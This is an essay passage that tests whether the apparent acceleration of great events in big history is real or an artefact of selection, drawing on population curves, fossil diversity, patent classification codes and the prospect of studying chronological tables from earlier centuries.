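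Korotayev and LePoire divide the history of the universe in two. From the Big Bang to the formation of galaxies, stars and planets, change slowed down, and it sped up only with life. The slowdown shows how a real process can space events logarithmically. The early universe cooled quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and each stage began when the temperature had fallen far enough. Physicists can therefore predict the spacing from theory and the measured temperature, without relying on a list of stages. Nothing comparable predicts when the next great event in the history of life should occur.

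### Quantities that nobody had to select

World population and output come closest to such a measurement for human history. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits hyperbolas to population since the year 1000 and to world output since about 700, and output rises more steeply. Kononov's objection matters less here, because the best evidence covers 1650–1970, which is long enough to show growth faster than exponential. At least part of the acceleration in the last few centuries before 1970 is therefore real.

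Since the early 1970s, population has fallen behind the hyperbola, which lets us test whether inventions depend on the number of people. Dividing the constant in the population formula by the one in the formula for the Modis list gives one milestone per 105 billion person-years. In 1995, when the Internet enters the list, there were about 5.7 billion people, so the next milestone was due about 18 years later, around 2013. The next entry on Modis's newer list is AI, in 2023, which makes the gap 28 years, or 1.5 times the prediction. The line's predictions are usually off by about a quarter, so this is a poor fit, but one gap is weak evidence, and a different author might have put the smartphone in between.

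The number of kinds of animals in the fossil record is the closest equivalent to a population count for the period before humans. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* reports that the diversity of life over roughly the last 540 million years fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential or a logistic curve. Exponential growth requires only that existing groups produce new ones, while a hyperbola implies a stronger feedback, in which greater diversity also raises the rate at which each group does so.

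This supports real acceleration without relying on anyone's list of great events. But fossil diversity also depends on the chance that a species is recorded, which falls with age because less rock survives from older periods for palaeontologists to search. The same formula applies, with λ as the number of species alive and p as the chance that a species left a fossil somebody has found. Here p can be estimated, for example from how often a group is missing from rocks between two periods in which it is known to have lived, whereas the chance that an event enters a list of milestones can't be checked this way.

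### Counting by a fixed rule

Applying a fixed rule for what counts in equal windows of time would keep an event's chance of being listed constant. The United States patent record comes close to this. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* counts both the patents, whose number has grown exponentially, and the technology codes that the patent office uses to classify them. The number of distinct codes grew linearly until about 1980, so new kinds of technology appeared at a steady rate.

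On Korotayev's curve, the rate of great events rose by a factor of 2.6 between 1900 and 1980, from one per 63 years to one per 24. The rate of new patent codes did not rise with it. This is the clearest case where a count made by a fixed rule disagrees with the milestone lists, though it covers only one country and about two centuries. Officials decide when an invention needs a new code, and a code for a kind of button counts as much as one for nuclear reactors. Patents also cover many inventions that no list of milestones would mention. The patent record therefore shows that technology can grow without following a hyperbola, but it does not show that the greatest breakthroughs came at a steady rate.

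Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* lists four breakthroughs in computer science: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's designs of 1834–1840, the theory of computation and the first working computers of 1931–1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The intervals between them are about two centuries, one century and half a century. Schmidhuber extrapolated this halving to predict the next radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040.

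The article also uses an estimate that computing power grows by a factor of about 1,000 every ten years. This growth is exponential and does not converge on a date, so the measured part of computing follows a different curve from the list of its breakthroughs. Both could still be right, since important inventions need not come at regular intervals in a machine's speed, but the growth in speed does not confirm that the gaps between breakthroughs keep halving.

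A sharper test would use lists of great moments in a field that people agree has slowed down, such as cathedral building. If the events on these lists also crowded towards the present, selection would be the likely cause, because cathedral building itself slowed. If they thinned out after the Middle Ages, that would show that list makers can record a slowdown. Many specialist histories must contain such lists, but nobody seems to have collected them for this purpose.

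### Lists from other centuries

The most direct test would use lists compiled long before 2000. If great events really accelerated towards the present, and list makers in every century applied the same standard, then a list from 1800, with 1800 as its anchor date, should have few entries from its last two centuries. Its line would break off, as the Modis list's line does when the list is cut off at 1775. If list makers instead favour their own times, the line should run straight down to the last ten or twenty years before 1800, with about as many entries per decade as a modern list has at the same distance from its own anchor date.

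Nobody seems to have done this. The nearest attempts are the list for 1906 that a blogger made up a century later, and Schmidhuber's imaginary historians of 1525. Both support selection as the explanation, but they come from critics who knew what they wanted to show.

Printed chronicles and encyclopaedias have included chronological tables for centuries, so the material exists, but the older tables cover a short span. Before geologists worked out the age of the Earth, most European chroniclers dated the creation to about 4000 BC. A table printed in 1700 therefore runs from about 5,700 years before its publication to about ten, which is less than three factors of ten on the logarithmic axis. The slope can vary a good deal over so short a range, so it would be better to count the entries in the table's last fifty or hundred years and compare that count with the number in modern lists for the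 same years.

For example, if tables from around 1700 name eight great events between 1600 and 1700 and modern lists of similar length name one, then seven of the eight have dropped out. Repeating the count for tables from 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900 would show how quickly events disappear from lists as they age, which is the function p(T) over about three centuries. Dividing the density of a modern list by p(T) would give an estimate of the true rate. The tables would have to be compiled for similar purposes, because a chronicle of kings and battles will not lose entries at the same rate as a history of inventions.
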